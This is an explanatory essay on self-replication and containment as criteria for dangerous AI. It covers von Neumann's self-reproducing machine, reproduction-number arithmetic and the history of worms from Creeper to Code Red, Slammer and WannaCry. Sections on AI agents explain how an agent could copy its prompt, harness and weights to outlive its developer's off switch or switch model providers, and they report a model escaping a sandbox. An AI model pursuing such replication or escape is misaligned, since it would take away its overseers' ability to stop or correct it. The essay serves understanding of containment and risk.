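# Self-replication and containment as criteria for dangerous AI systems

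## What makes a self-replicating program different from an ordinary tool

A system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. Bacteria and some computer programs do this. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term means that a system sets up running copies of itself on other computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, all treat self-replication as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI.

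Discussions of self-replication usually also cover containment, the measures that keep a system inside a chosen environment by isolating it, limiting its access, or making it depend on something that only that environment supplies. These measures are meant to prevent persistence beyond control, in which a system keeps running even though its maker or operator wants to stop it and no longer can.

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, defined a worm as a program that can run independently and can "propagate a complete working version of itself on to other machines". A virus inserts itself into another program or file and spreads only when that host runs. *Worm*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, adds that a worm needs no user action to begin spreading.

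Neither definition mentions malice. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, written around 1994, the virus researcher Bontchev insisted that a program can be a virus without being malicious, or the reverse. He also found the best-known formal definition, by the computer scientist Fred Cohen, too broad for practical use, because it includes a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) that compiles its own source, and a disk-copying utility that copies the disk it is stored on. A person has to order each copy these programs make of themselves, and the danger begins when copying continues without such orders.

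### Von Neumann's scheme

It is not obvious that a machine can copy itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another must hold a complete description of what it builds. To build itself, a machine would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem in a 1948 lecture, published in 1951. He returned to his solution in lectures he gave in 1949, which were published in 1966, after his death.

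His design has three working parts and a tape:

- A constructor, A, reads a description of any machine from a tape and builds that machine out of loose parts.
- A copier, B, duplicates any tape.
- A controller, C, starts the other two in the right order.

Let φ(X) denote the tape that describes machine X, and suppose the combined machine A + B + C starts with the tape φ(A + B + C). The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a second A + B + C. Finally, it attaches the copied tape to the new machine and separates them from the original. There are now two machines, each with its own tape, and both can repeat the process.

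The regress never starts, because the tape describes only the machine. The copier makes the offspring's tape by duplicating the marks without interpreting them. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, compares the arrangement to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own instruction manual, which is also built of Lego.

The copier in this scheme does not interpret what it copies, so a system can reproduce itself without understanding how it works. Every ordinary computer can already do the copying half of the scheme, since it can duplicate any file exactly. The remaining difficulty for a program is finding another machine where its copy can run.

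Von Neumann's design also allows the description to include any further machine D, which each generation then builds along with the copying apparatus (A, B and C). A random error in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error in the part that describes D is inherited, and the altered D spreads as readily as the original. Von Neumann included this capacity for heritable change in what he meant by self-reproduction, partly to exclude growing crystals, which multiply in a trivial sense.

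*From Idea to Reality* points out that the design had no account of fuel or energy and no means of self-repair, and that von Neumann assumed a supply of parts. He knew this mattered, and said it was meaningless to call an automaton good or bad "without telling in what milieu it operates". The same program may spread freely on one network and be inert on another, which is why containment can work.

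### Growth, the off switch and recall

An ordinary tool keeps doing harm only while people keep using it. A faulty spreadsheet program, for example, corrupts its users' accounts, but the damage stops growing when they close it. A worm needs a person only to release it. After that, each copy produces the next, and the harm grows even if the worm carries no destructive code because, as Bontchev observed, every copy takes up disk space, memory and processor time on a machine without the owner's consent.

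A self-replicating program is also harder for its maker to stop. Someone who runs an ordinary program on their own computer can end it there, but if a worm's author does the same, the copies on other computers keep running. Bontchev added that a replicator may reach systems that did not exist when it was written, so its author could not have tested it on them.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in a self-replicating program. All large programs contain bugs, and a vendor normally issues a correction. For a virus, Bontchev called the task of revoking every existing copy and replacing it with a repaired version "almost untreatable". Nobody can recall ordinary software once people have downloaded it either, but abandoned software dwindles as its users lose interest, while a faulty replicator can keep producing faulty copies long after its author has found the fault.

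How far these three differences hold depends on where the program runs. Cohen proposed a self-copying maintenance program that would move around a local network deleting temporary files. It would enter only machines where the administrator had placed a certain file as an invitation, and removing those files would shut down every copy. Bontchev accepted that an administrator could both stop the program and send out corrections on such a network. He still rejected the proposal, because a scheduled task on each machine does the same work with fewer resources and because an attacker could easily remove the check for the invitation. Replication alone therefore does not defeat an off switch. The problem arises with open-world spread, meaning replication in an environment nobody administers as a whole, such as the public internet.

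Even a worm written with good intentions alters other people's machines without their consent. Some people have suggested worms that would travel the internet repairing security holes, but *Benevolent Worms*, by the security writer Schneier, calls this a terrible idea for that reason.

### The reproduction number

Whether a released replicator dies out or takes over depends largely on its reproduction number, R, a term from epidemiology. R is the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. If a population starts with N copies and R stays constant, it has N × Rⁿ copies after n generations. Here are 100 copies followed through ten generations at two values of R.

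| Generation | R = 0.8 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 150 |
| 2 | 64 | 225 |
| 5 | 33 | 759 |
| 10 | 11 | 5,767 |

The population grows only if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1. Below 1 it shrinks, but at R = 0.8 the original 100 copies still lead to about 500 in total before the population dies out. At R = 1.5, the total reaches about 17,100 after ten generations.

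R is the rate at which a copy makes new ones multiplied by how long it survives. If each copy makes a new one every two days and defenders take three days on average to find and remove it, R is 1.5. If they take 1.6 days, R is 0.8. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without preventing every infection, by removing copies faster or making more copying attempts fail until R is below 1. R also falls as a program runs out of targets. A worm with R = 1.5 on a fresh network stops growing once a third of the machines it could have entered are immune or already infected, because a third of its attempts then fail and R drops to 1.

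R does not measure speed, since ten generations may take an hour or a year. It is also an average, so chance can decide whether a small population survives. If the number of offspring per copy varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, a line that starts from a single copy with R = 1.5 still dies out about 42% of the time. If it starts from a hundred copies, the chance of dying out is negligible.

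### What an AI agent consists of, and which parts travel

A worm of the older kind is one piece of code. An AI agent has several parts, and they need not travel together.

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's weights are a file of numbers that holds what it has learned and does nothing until a computer runs it. A model of 100 billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes and needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Ordinary software called a harness passes text to the model, carries out the commands in its replies, returns the results and keeps notes, so that the model can work in steps. The agent also has instructions (its prompt), which set its task and manner, and often a memory of what it has done. The harness and the model each need a computer to run on, though they may be on different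 ones.

A replicating system that involves AI may therefore copy any of four things, and each leaves the off switch in different hands.

A traditional worm runs fixed code and may contain no AI. The owner of each infected machine can remove the copy there, and the maker of the software it exploits can fix the vulnerability with an update. The worm's author cannot shut it down unless the design includes a way to do so, as Cohen's did.

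A self-replicating prompt is a piece of text that spreads between applications built on language models. One application reads the text, in an email for instance, and the text leads the model to include it in the application's output, which another application then reads. Air and colleagues rightly class this as a different threat from models that copy themselves, since the model itself is not copied. Each application's operator can filter the text or disconnect the application. If many of the applications use one company's model, that company can interrupt all of those applications.

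An agent can copy its instructions and memory to a new server while the model stays with its provider. The files that distinguish one agent from another may amount to tens of kilobytes of text, and anyone can download a common harness. The copy starts up on the new server and sends its requests over the internet to the company that runs the model. That company can cut it off by closing the account, and so can the firm that rents out the server. Both must first recognise the copy among many legitimate customers, and an agent that can switch to a second provider keeps running after it loses the first.

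Air and colleagues count the prompt, weights and harness together as what an agent must copy, and they point out that a replica with all three has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. The developer can then no longer switch it off. Only someone with control of the machine can stop it: the machine's owner, the company that hosts it, or whoever can cut its power or network. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, the weights must first get out of the developer's systems. When a model copies its own weights out, this is called self-exfiltration. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, has no such barrier. The agent needs only the instructions and a suitable computer, because it can download the weights from a public site.

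### Leaving, copying and lasting

When people say that an AI system has "escaped" or "replicated", they may mean that it can leave its environment, copy itself, or persist over time. A system that can do one of these things can't necessarily do the others.

A system can escape containment without copying itself. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Mythos, an Anthropic model, got out of a sandbox (a closed testing environment) without transferring its weights or replicating. A system can also replicate within an environment it already has access to. Cohen's maintenance program would have done this inside one network, and AI agents have done it in experiments where researchers gave them access to the target machine from the start. A single program can also keep running where it is, with no copies, if its operator can no longer log in and nobody else will turn the server off.

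Copying makes a program more likely to persist, within limits. Suppose a clean-up removes each copy with 90% probability. A lone copy has a 10% chance of surviving. With twenty copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and one survivor can rebuild the population if R is still above 1. But this calculation assumes that each copy's survival is independent of the others. If twenty agents all depend on one provider's model, the provider can disable them all at once by cutting off their access, whereas stopping twenty machines that each hold the weights takes twenty separate interventions. Investigators therefore need to know what the copies share before they can infer much from their number.

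All three questions concern capability. Air and colleagues distinguish this from propensity, which is whether a system would do any of these things unasked, and their experiments measure only capability. If an agent copies itself because a researcher told it to, we learn that it can, but not how often it would try without the instruction. The distinction hardly arises for a worm with fixed code, because its author wrote it to copy itself.

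## The first worms and the first loss of control, 1971-1988

Programs that move between computers by themselves are almost as old as computer networks. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a demonstration called Creeper for the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. Creeper started printing a file on one machine, stopped, found another machine with the same operating system, moved there with its files, and started running again. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, point out that it used one machine at a time, so it travelled without replicating. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as it moved. A companion program, Reaper, searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Shoch and Hupp pieced this history together from participants' recollections and warned that it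 was probably incomplete. They mention no trouble from either program.

### The Xerox worms

Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Many sat idle at night, running a memory test. They wanted to use the idle machines together as one large computer, so they needed a program that could gather free machines and replace any that dropped out. They called it a worm, after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a program that nobody can kill while the network exists.

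Each participating machine ran one segment of the worm. The segments regularly sent each other status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead and assigned one segment to find a replacement. That segment sent a short query to each machine on the network, in ascending order of address. A machine running the memory test replied that it was free. The segment then signaled it to restart over the network, which Altos did routinely, but to load its program from the segment instead of the usual server. The new machine received a copy of the running worm and joined the group.

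This arrangement relied on cooperation. An Alto would restart from the network only if it accepted the request, and users could take a machine back at any time by restarting it. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code needed to write to a disk, to protect any disk left in an idle machine.

The worms performed useful tasks. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another stored a list of wake-up calls on several machines, so that no single failure would lose it, and telephoned people at the times they had chosen. A third divided the work of drawing animated films among machines. The most practical one loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines to find which pairs had trouble communicating, a test that would have been very awkward to start by hand.

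Early in the experiments, the researchers left a small worm running overnight on a few machines, with no task except to keep itself going. The next morning they found dozens of machines apparently crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one, it ran for a moment, then the worm loaded itself and the machine crashed again. The building was large, some machines were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones still held working segments.

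Shoch and Hupp had prepared for something like this because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". Every segment would stop, no matter what it was doing, when it received a particular packet (a short message sent over the network). They sent the packet from a separate control program and all worm activity stopped, but about 100 machines around the building were left dead and people had to restart them.

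They never established the cause, but they guessed that one copy had been corrupted in transfer, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. This would explain why the worm kept recruiting machines. It was programmed to recruit one machine for each one missing, which should have kept its size constant. But a machine that crashed at once never counted as a recruit, so the worm kept searching for another.

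The researchers found other faults that could make a worm grow. If someone disconnected the middle of the network cable, a worm with one segment at each end became two worms, because each segment treated the other as failed and started a replacement. Reconnecting the cable then left twice as many segments as intended. The researchers responded by having segments exchange more information and by making a segment shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could restrict or stop any worm that grew beyond set limits. After this initial period, the worms ran without fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

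The stop packet worked partly because one laboratory controlled the whole network and the worm's surviving segments still responded to the packet as programmed. Going from room to room to stop each copy would have been much slower.

### Cohen's virus and the limits of detection

As a graduate student at the University of Southern California, Fred Cohen showed that a virus can spread without idle machines or software vulnerabilities. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of a paper he first presented in 1984, defines a virus as a program that can change other programs so that each contains a copy of the virus, which need not be identical to the original. The Xerox worms were not viruses under this definition because they spread without modifying other programs.

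The definition matters because of how people share a computer. Each user has permission to change only some files, and a program normally has the permissions of whoever runs it. If Alice runs an infected program, the virus can infect any program she may change. If Bob then runs one of those infected programs, the virus can infect his as well. It can keep spreading this way until an administrator runs an infected program, which gives the virus permission to change every file.

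Cohen tested the idea on a working Unix machine in November 1983, with the administrators' consent. The first virus took eight hours to write. He hid it in a new program for displaying file structures and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. As precautions, he carried out every infection by hand and designed the virus to do no damage and to leave traces he could follow. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reports that in each of five trials the virus gained full rights over the system in under an hour. The fastest trial took less than five minutes, and the average was under half an hour. Even users who knew about the test were infected. Each infection took less than half a second, and users did not notice the delay.

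After hearing the results, the administrators banned further security experiments on their system, including Cohen's plan to add records that would help trace a virus. He negotiated for months to test other systems and mostly failed. In July 1984 he got two weeks on a machine that enforced Bell-LaPadula, a military secrecy policy. The policy prevents secret information from flowing down to users with lower clearance, but it lets users with high clearance read files, and so run programs, from lower levels. Cohen's virus spread this way from a lower security level to a higher one, which showed that a policy designed to protect secrets does not necessarily stop a virus.

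Cohen then considered whether a program could detect every virus. He proved that none can, by supposing that one existed and deriving a contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a procedure D that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code.
3. Make CV infect another program if D answers "not a virus", and leave other programs alone if D answers "virus".
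4. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

D gives a wrong answer either way, so no such procedure can exist. The argument applies to every proposed detector because each one is a program that CV can include.

A detector that watches what a program does, instead of examining its code, faces the same problem. Cohen's example was a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, the case that later led Bontchev to call Cohen's definition of a virus too broad. Compiling is the program's ordinary job, and whether that counts as infection depends on what the compiler is given. The detector would have to judge that input by examining its code, which Cohen had already proved impossible in general.

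The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program, so much practical detection is still possible. Detecting one known virus can be easy. Cohen's sample virus carried the marker 1234567 on its first line so that it would not infect the same file twice, and he described a replacement run command that would refuse any file with that marker. An attacker could get past it by shortening the marker to 123456. Cohen concluded that some detector exists for every virus, but that no detector catches every virus. The first claim seems too strong, since 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists the existence of undetectable viruses as a second classic result alongside Cohen's.

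A detector that makes mistakes can still be useful. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses, and raising an alert when a program did something rare in normal use. A system can even block every virus if it is allowed to reject harmless programs too. For example, a machine that runs only programs on a short approved list refuses every unlisted virus, but it also refuses almost all other programs. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

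For certain protection, Cohen looked instead at how information moves. A virus can reach everyone on a system if users share information, if recipients can pass it on, and if a recipient's machine can run it as a program. Removing any one of these conditions limits the spread, at a cost:

- Without sharing, a virus cannot leave the group of users where it started, but those users cannot benefit from anyone else's work.
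- If the machine's functions are fixed, so that nothing a user receives can run as a program, there is nothing to infect. Nobody can develop software on such a machine either.
- Limits on passing things on are less drastic. The system could count how many times users had shared a file and make it unusable above a set number. With a limit of one, Alice could accept a file from Bob without worrying about whom Bob had trusted.

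Only the last of these seemed practical to Cohen for general use, but tracing exactly which information has influenced which file takes too much computation. A real system therefore has to overestimate that influence, so it puts more and more files off limits and becomes increasingly isolated. He concluded that "the only provably 'safe' policy as of this time is isolationism".

Slowing a virus is much easier than excluding it with certainty. Cohen measured sharing on Unix systems in August 1984 and found that a small number of users accounted for most of it. He estimated that protecting those users would greatly slow an infection, which lowers the reproduction number, R, without isolating every user. Removing a virus from a running system is harder, because cleaned programs can be reinfected. Cohen thought a Reaper-like cleaning program would probably have to spread faster than the virus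 unless administrators took some users offline and cleaned their files separately.

Few people outside the field treated any of this as urgent. *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003) reports that three years after Cohen's 1984 paper, the US National Science Foundation turned down his request to fund work on countermeasures. Cohen recalled being told that the subject "wasn't of current interest". In December 1987, a Christmas card sent by email brought down IBM's worldwide network because it contained a program that sent out further copies. Eleven months later, the Morris worm disrupted the internet.

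### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment in his case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how inadequate the network's security was. He started the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

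The worm entered machines through flaws in two common network programs, by guessing passwords, and through arrangements that let one computer's users into another without a password. Once inside, it gathered the addresses of other machines and tried them in turn. It could run only on two kinds of computer with certain versions of Unix, but universities and laboratories had many of these. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reconstructs the spread from messages and logs. The worm had reached Stanford by nine in the evening, and Berkeley, Princeton and Maryland by eleven. At 2:38 in the morning a Berkeley researcher wrote to a mailing list that they were under attack.

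Morris had meant the worm to go unnoticed. It was supposed to use little computing time, and several copies on one machine would have slowed it down and made them noticeable, so each new copy was to check for an existing one and stop running if it found one. Morris realized that administrators could make their machines immune with a small program that always answered "yes, a copy is here", so he programmed the worm to ignore a "yes" one time in seven and install itself anyway. In Spafford's slightly different description, one worm in seven, chosen at random, became "immortal" and never checked for others.

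Morris had underestimated how often copies would arrive at the same machine. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If that many attempts had succeeded on a vulnerable machine, and one in seven had left a permanent copy, about 32 would have accumulated by 7:30. Each copy also attacked other machines, so the rate of arrivals rose as the number of copies grew.

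The one-in-seven rule also removed the usual limit on a worm's growth, the shortage of uninfected machines. Even when every vulnerable machine was already infected, a copy that broke into more than seven of them during its lifetime would leave, on average, more than one lasting successor. Morris had expected shutdowns to clear the copies away, since shutting down a machine killed any worm on it, but machines typically shut down only once every week or two, which was far too slow to contain the growth.

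Details of the code made the overload worse. When two copies did find each other, the one due to quit spent a long time guessing passwords before it stopped, and more copies arrived in the meantime. On a busy machine the check for other copies could fail and leave both running, so an overloaded machine was more likely to collect further copies. At the University of Utah, the average number of processes waiting to run reached 100 within an hour or so of infection, when fewer than 10 was normal for a machine of that type. Princeton's main machine crashed when its average reached 68.

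When Morris realised what was happening, he telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 in the morning with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The message took well over 24 hours to get through because of the load on the network and its machines. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 that morning did not reach the University of Maryland until nine in the evening. Many sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, so they missed the repairs that Berkeley was distributing over the same network. An informal group of Unix experts nevertheless worked out how to stop the worm within about a day. Most machines were back on the internet by 8 November, though monitors recorded attempts by surviving copies until early December.

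Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected, and the safest estimate is thousands. The usual figure is 6,000, but *Computer Security* (1989), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, qualifies it with "reportedly" and "up to". The same report puts the size of the internet at over 60,000 computers, so 6,000 looks more like a guess of one tenth than a count. Spafford, who was well placed to judge, wrote that the worm affected less than 5% of the machines, which would be under 3,000. A proper count would have been difficult because the worm deleted its files from disk after loading them into memory, restarting a machine removed it, and no organisation was in charge of the whole internet.

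### Intent, error and the law

Neither Morris nor the Xerox researchers wanted to crash anyone's computer. GAO found no permanent damage from the Morris worm, and Spafford noted that it contained no code to cause any, though Morris could easily have added some. In both cases the failure came from the part of the program that controlled the number of copies. At Xerox the cause was probably a damaged copy of the program, and Morris chose the wrong ratio. Someone with harmless aims can therefore lose control of a replicator through a small error, although "harmless" fits Shoch and Hupp better than Morris, who broke into other people's machines and tried to make his program hard to find and remove. Spafford, writing before Morris had given any explanation, considered the motive a mystery and thought it wrong to infer an innocent one from the code.

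The two episodes ended differently mainly because the Xerox worm had a stop signal. Morris's code had no way to halt the spread, and adding one would have conflicted with his wish to keep the worm running, since any administrator who discovered the signal could have used it too. He had included the one-in-seven rule to resist that kind of interference. GAO also reported that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage or exposed private information.

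The incident led to the first standing organisation for such emergencies. About 50 specialists met officials of the National Computer Security Center on 8 November. They concluded that the worm had been stopped so quickly because of personal contacts among Unix experts, not any formal mechanism, and recommended a permanent crisis centre. According to Spafford, another break-in, on a military network at the end of November, prompted the Defense Department's research agency DARPA to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT's remit covered only ARPANET and the military network MILNET, so problems elsewhere on the internet might still have no one to handle them. In June 1989, GAO recommended that the agencies funding the research networks form a joint group to coordinate security across the whole internet.

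GAO also doubted that a prosecution would be straightforward. No federal law specifically covered viruses, and the closest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, was untested in such cases. It applied to anyone who "intentionally" gained unauthorised access to certain computers and, by damaging information or preventing others from using the machines, caused a loss of $1,000 or more. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. A jury convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

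On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction in 1991. In the 1984 version of the statute, Congress had put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, but in 1986 it wrote "intentionally" only once, before the access. The court concluded that the only intent prosecutors had to prove was intent to gain access, so Morris's failure to foresee what the worm would do once inside was no defence. Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that he had used the network programs in ways unrelated to their purpose and had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

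## Worm epidemics and what ended them, 1989-2017

For more than a decade after the Morris worm, worms that spread without help from users stayed fairly small. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, mentions WANK, which attacked machines on the SPAN network in October 1989, and Ramen and Lion, both from early 2001. Then, on 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

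Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye had announced the flaw on 18 June, and Microsoft released a fix on 26 June. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and did little harm because of a programming mistake. Each copy was supposed to attack random internet addresses, but every copy generated the same list, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier ones had already tried. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected 2,000 machines a minute at its peak.

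That night Stuart Staniford, president of Silicon Defense, worked out a mathematical model of the outbreak and sent it to a security mailing list. He described the work as "late night, hasty math" (Staniford 2001, *Code-Red*), but later studies of worms adopted the model.

### The logistic model

Suppose that N machines on the internet are vulnerable and that a is the share of them already infected, so N × a copies are running. At the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean, each copy infects K machines an hour. Later, some of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm. Only a fraction 1 − a are clean, so its rate falls to K(1 − a). The number of new infections in a short time dt is therefore:

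N da = (N a) × K(1 − a) × dt

Dividing both sides by N and by dt gives the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population of limited size:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Its solution is:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. The number of infected machines grows exponentially well before T. Well after T, growth slows toward zero because hardly any vulnerable machines are left to infect.

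Staniford fitted this curve to hourly counts of scans (attempts to contact a web server) at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio, and got a K of about 1.8 per hour. For a population of 360,000 vulnerable machines, the curve gives these numbers:

| Hours from the halfway point | Share infected | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002% | 7 |
| −4 | 0.07% | 270 |
| −2 | 2.7% | 9,600 |
| −1 | 14% | 51,000 |
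| 0 | 50% | 180,000 |
| +1 | 86% | 309,000 |
| +2 | 97% | 350,000 |

The worm takes about five hours to spread from one machine to 10,000, but only three more to reach 90% of the total. Defenders who wait until an outbreak is obvious therefore have very little time left.

The raw counts support the fit. Before the outbreak, the Chemical Abstracts Service was receiving about 13,300 scans an hour. Scans above that level numbered about 3,600 in the first hour of visible growth and 23,300 in the second, a 6.6-fold increase. With K at 1.8, the model predicts roughly sixfold growth per hour (e^1.8) while uninfected machines are plentiful. In the third hour the excess grew 4.4-fold, as expected when uninfected machines begin to run short.

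Staniford also used the model to argue that the worm eEye had analysed the week before could not have caused the outbreak. If all copies work through the same lists of addresses at the same speed, extra copies add almost nothing, and infections grow linearly. Only copies with different lists could produce the explosive growth in the data, so he concluded that someone had released a new version that morning. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that analysis of the code later confirmed this.

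This crude model assumes that all copies attack at the same speed and choose targets at random, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak. The number of vulnerable machines, N, drops out of the equation but still affects the worm's speed through K. A copy's K is the number of addresses it tries per hour multiplied by the fraction of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines, so patching half of those machines halves K.

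### Doubling times

While a is tiny, 1 − a is close to 1, so the number of infected machines grows in proportion to e^(Kt). It doubles when e^(Kt) = 2, at t = ln 2 / K. For Code Red, that is 0.693 / 1.8 = 0.385 hours, or about 23 minutes.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes instead. Part of the gap comes from a different estimate of K. A version of the Code Red paper credited to Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*, shows a fit with K = 1.6, but that gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. The 37 minutes is probably 1/K, since 1/1.6 of an hour is 37.5 minutes. That is the average time one copy takes to infect one other machine. The number of infected machines grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in that time, because the new copies start attacking as well. So 23 minutes is probably the more accurate doubling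 time.

Defenders can still use 1/K to work out how quickly they must remove copies of a worm. With K at 1.8 per hour, the reproduction number, R, stays below 1 only if the average copy survives for less than 1/1.8 of an hour, or about 33 minutes. Nobody could have cleaned hundreds of thousands of machines that quickly by hand.

### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread far faster. It started shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, using a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched in July 2002. According to Moore and colleagues, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the real number was higher.

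The difference in speed came mostly from how the two worms sent their attacks. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, so its copies spent most of their time waiting. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no reply. An infected machine could send these packets as fast as its internet connection allowed. The average in the early phase was about 4,000 a second, against roughly 11 for Code Red.

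The published figures for Slammer are inconsistent in the same way as the 37 minutes. Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy infected 7 machines a minute and equate this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but ln 2 / 7 of a minute is 5.9 seconds. This time the rate may be the mistaken figure. If a copy tried 4,000 addresses a second, and 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, it would have found about four vulnerable machines a minute, giving a doubling time of about ten seconds. Since 75,000 was a minimum, the true doubling time would have been somewhat shorter, which fits 8.5 seconds reasonably well.

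At that pace, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. It took longer because its own scans slowed its spread. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million scans a second, and parts of the network could carry no more. That was only about 700 scans a second per machine, far below the early average.

Slammer carried no destructive code, but the traffic it generated did serious damage. Airlines cancelled flights, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also mentions failures in Bank of America's cash machines and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

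Many administrators reacted within an hour by blocking the kind of packet Slammer used. This was easy to do because the packets were simple to recognise and almost no essential traffic resembled them. Blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections, because Slammer had already reached nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic. They also pointed out that a worm that stopped scanning after ten minutes could have stayed unnoticed on the machines it infected, many of which investigators might never have identified.

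### Why Code Red stopped, and came back

Code Red's growth ended because it ran out of machines to infect. The number of copies had almost stopped rising a few hours before midnight UTC on 19 July, when the worm stopped spreading by design. It was programmed to infect other machines only from the 1st to the 19th of each month, attack the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then lie dormant.

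The worm's author had aimed that attack at a fixed IP address, so it was very easy to avoid. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) wrote that everyone should be uncomfortable with how much the internet's stability depended on "luck, rather than proactive diligence".

The built-in stop also depended on each machine's clock. Some clocks were wrong, so copies on those machines kept spreading after the 19th and were still active on 1 August, when the other machines became open to attack again. Code Red then broke out a second time, with a K of about 0.7.

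Staniford and colleagues inferred from the lower K that slightly under 40% of the originally vulnerable machines were still vulnerable, and that owners had fixed the rest in eleven days. That estimate of repairs looks too high. Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of 10,000 of the addresses infected on 19 July. The patched share was rising by only about 1.5% a day in late July, and was 32% when the second outbreak began. Code Red also reached about 275,000 addresses on 1 August, roughly three quarters of the July total. Part of the difference is probably because some internet providers had temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which would have lowered K without fixing any machines.

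After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%, so the second outbreak prompted far more patching than the news coverage that had predicted it. Patching also varied by country, and by 14 August it had reached 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blamed the differences on poor communication of the threat outside English-speaking countries.

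Many owners may not have known that the warnings applied to them. The number of active infections rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Web servers normally run all night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Restarting such a machine removed the worm but left the flaw, and on 19 July the attacks were so frequent that some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

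The size of the August outbreak is hard to determine. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw the worm coming from two million addresses, but never from more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Providers often give a customer's computer a new address each time it connects, so a count that runs for days can include the same infected machine many times. The July figure is much more reliable because it covers a single day.

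### Switches and command servers

WannaCry, in May 2017, is the best-known case of a worm stopped by a kill switch. It encrypted files on Windows machines and demanded payment to restore them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports that the worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months.

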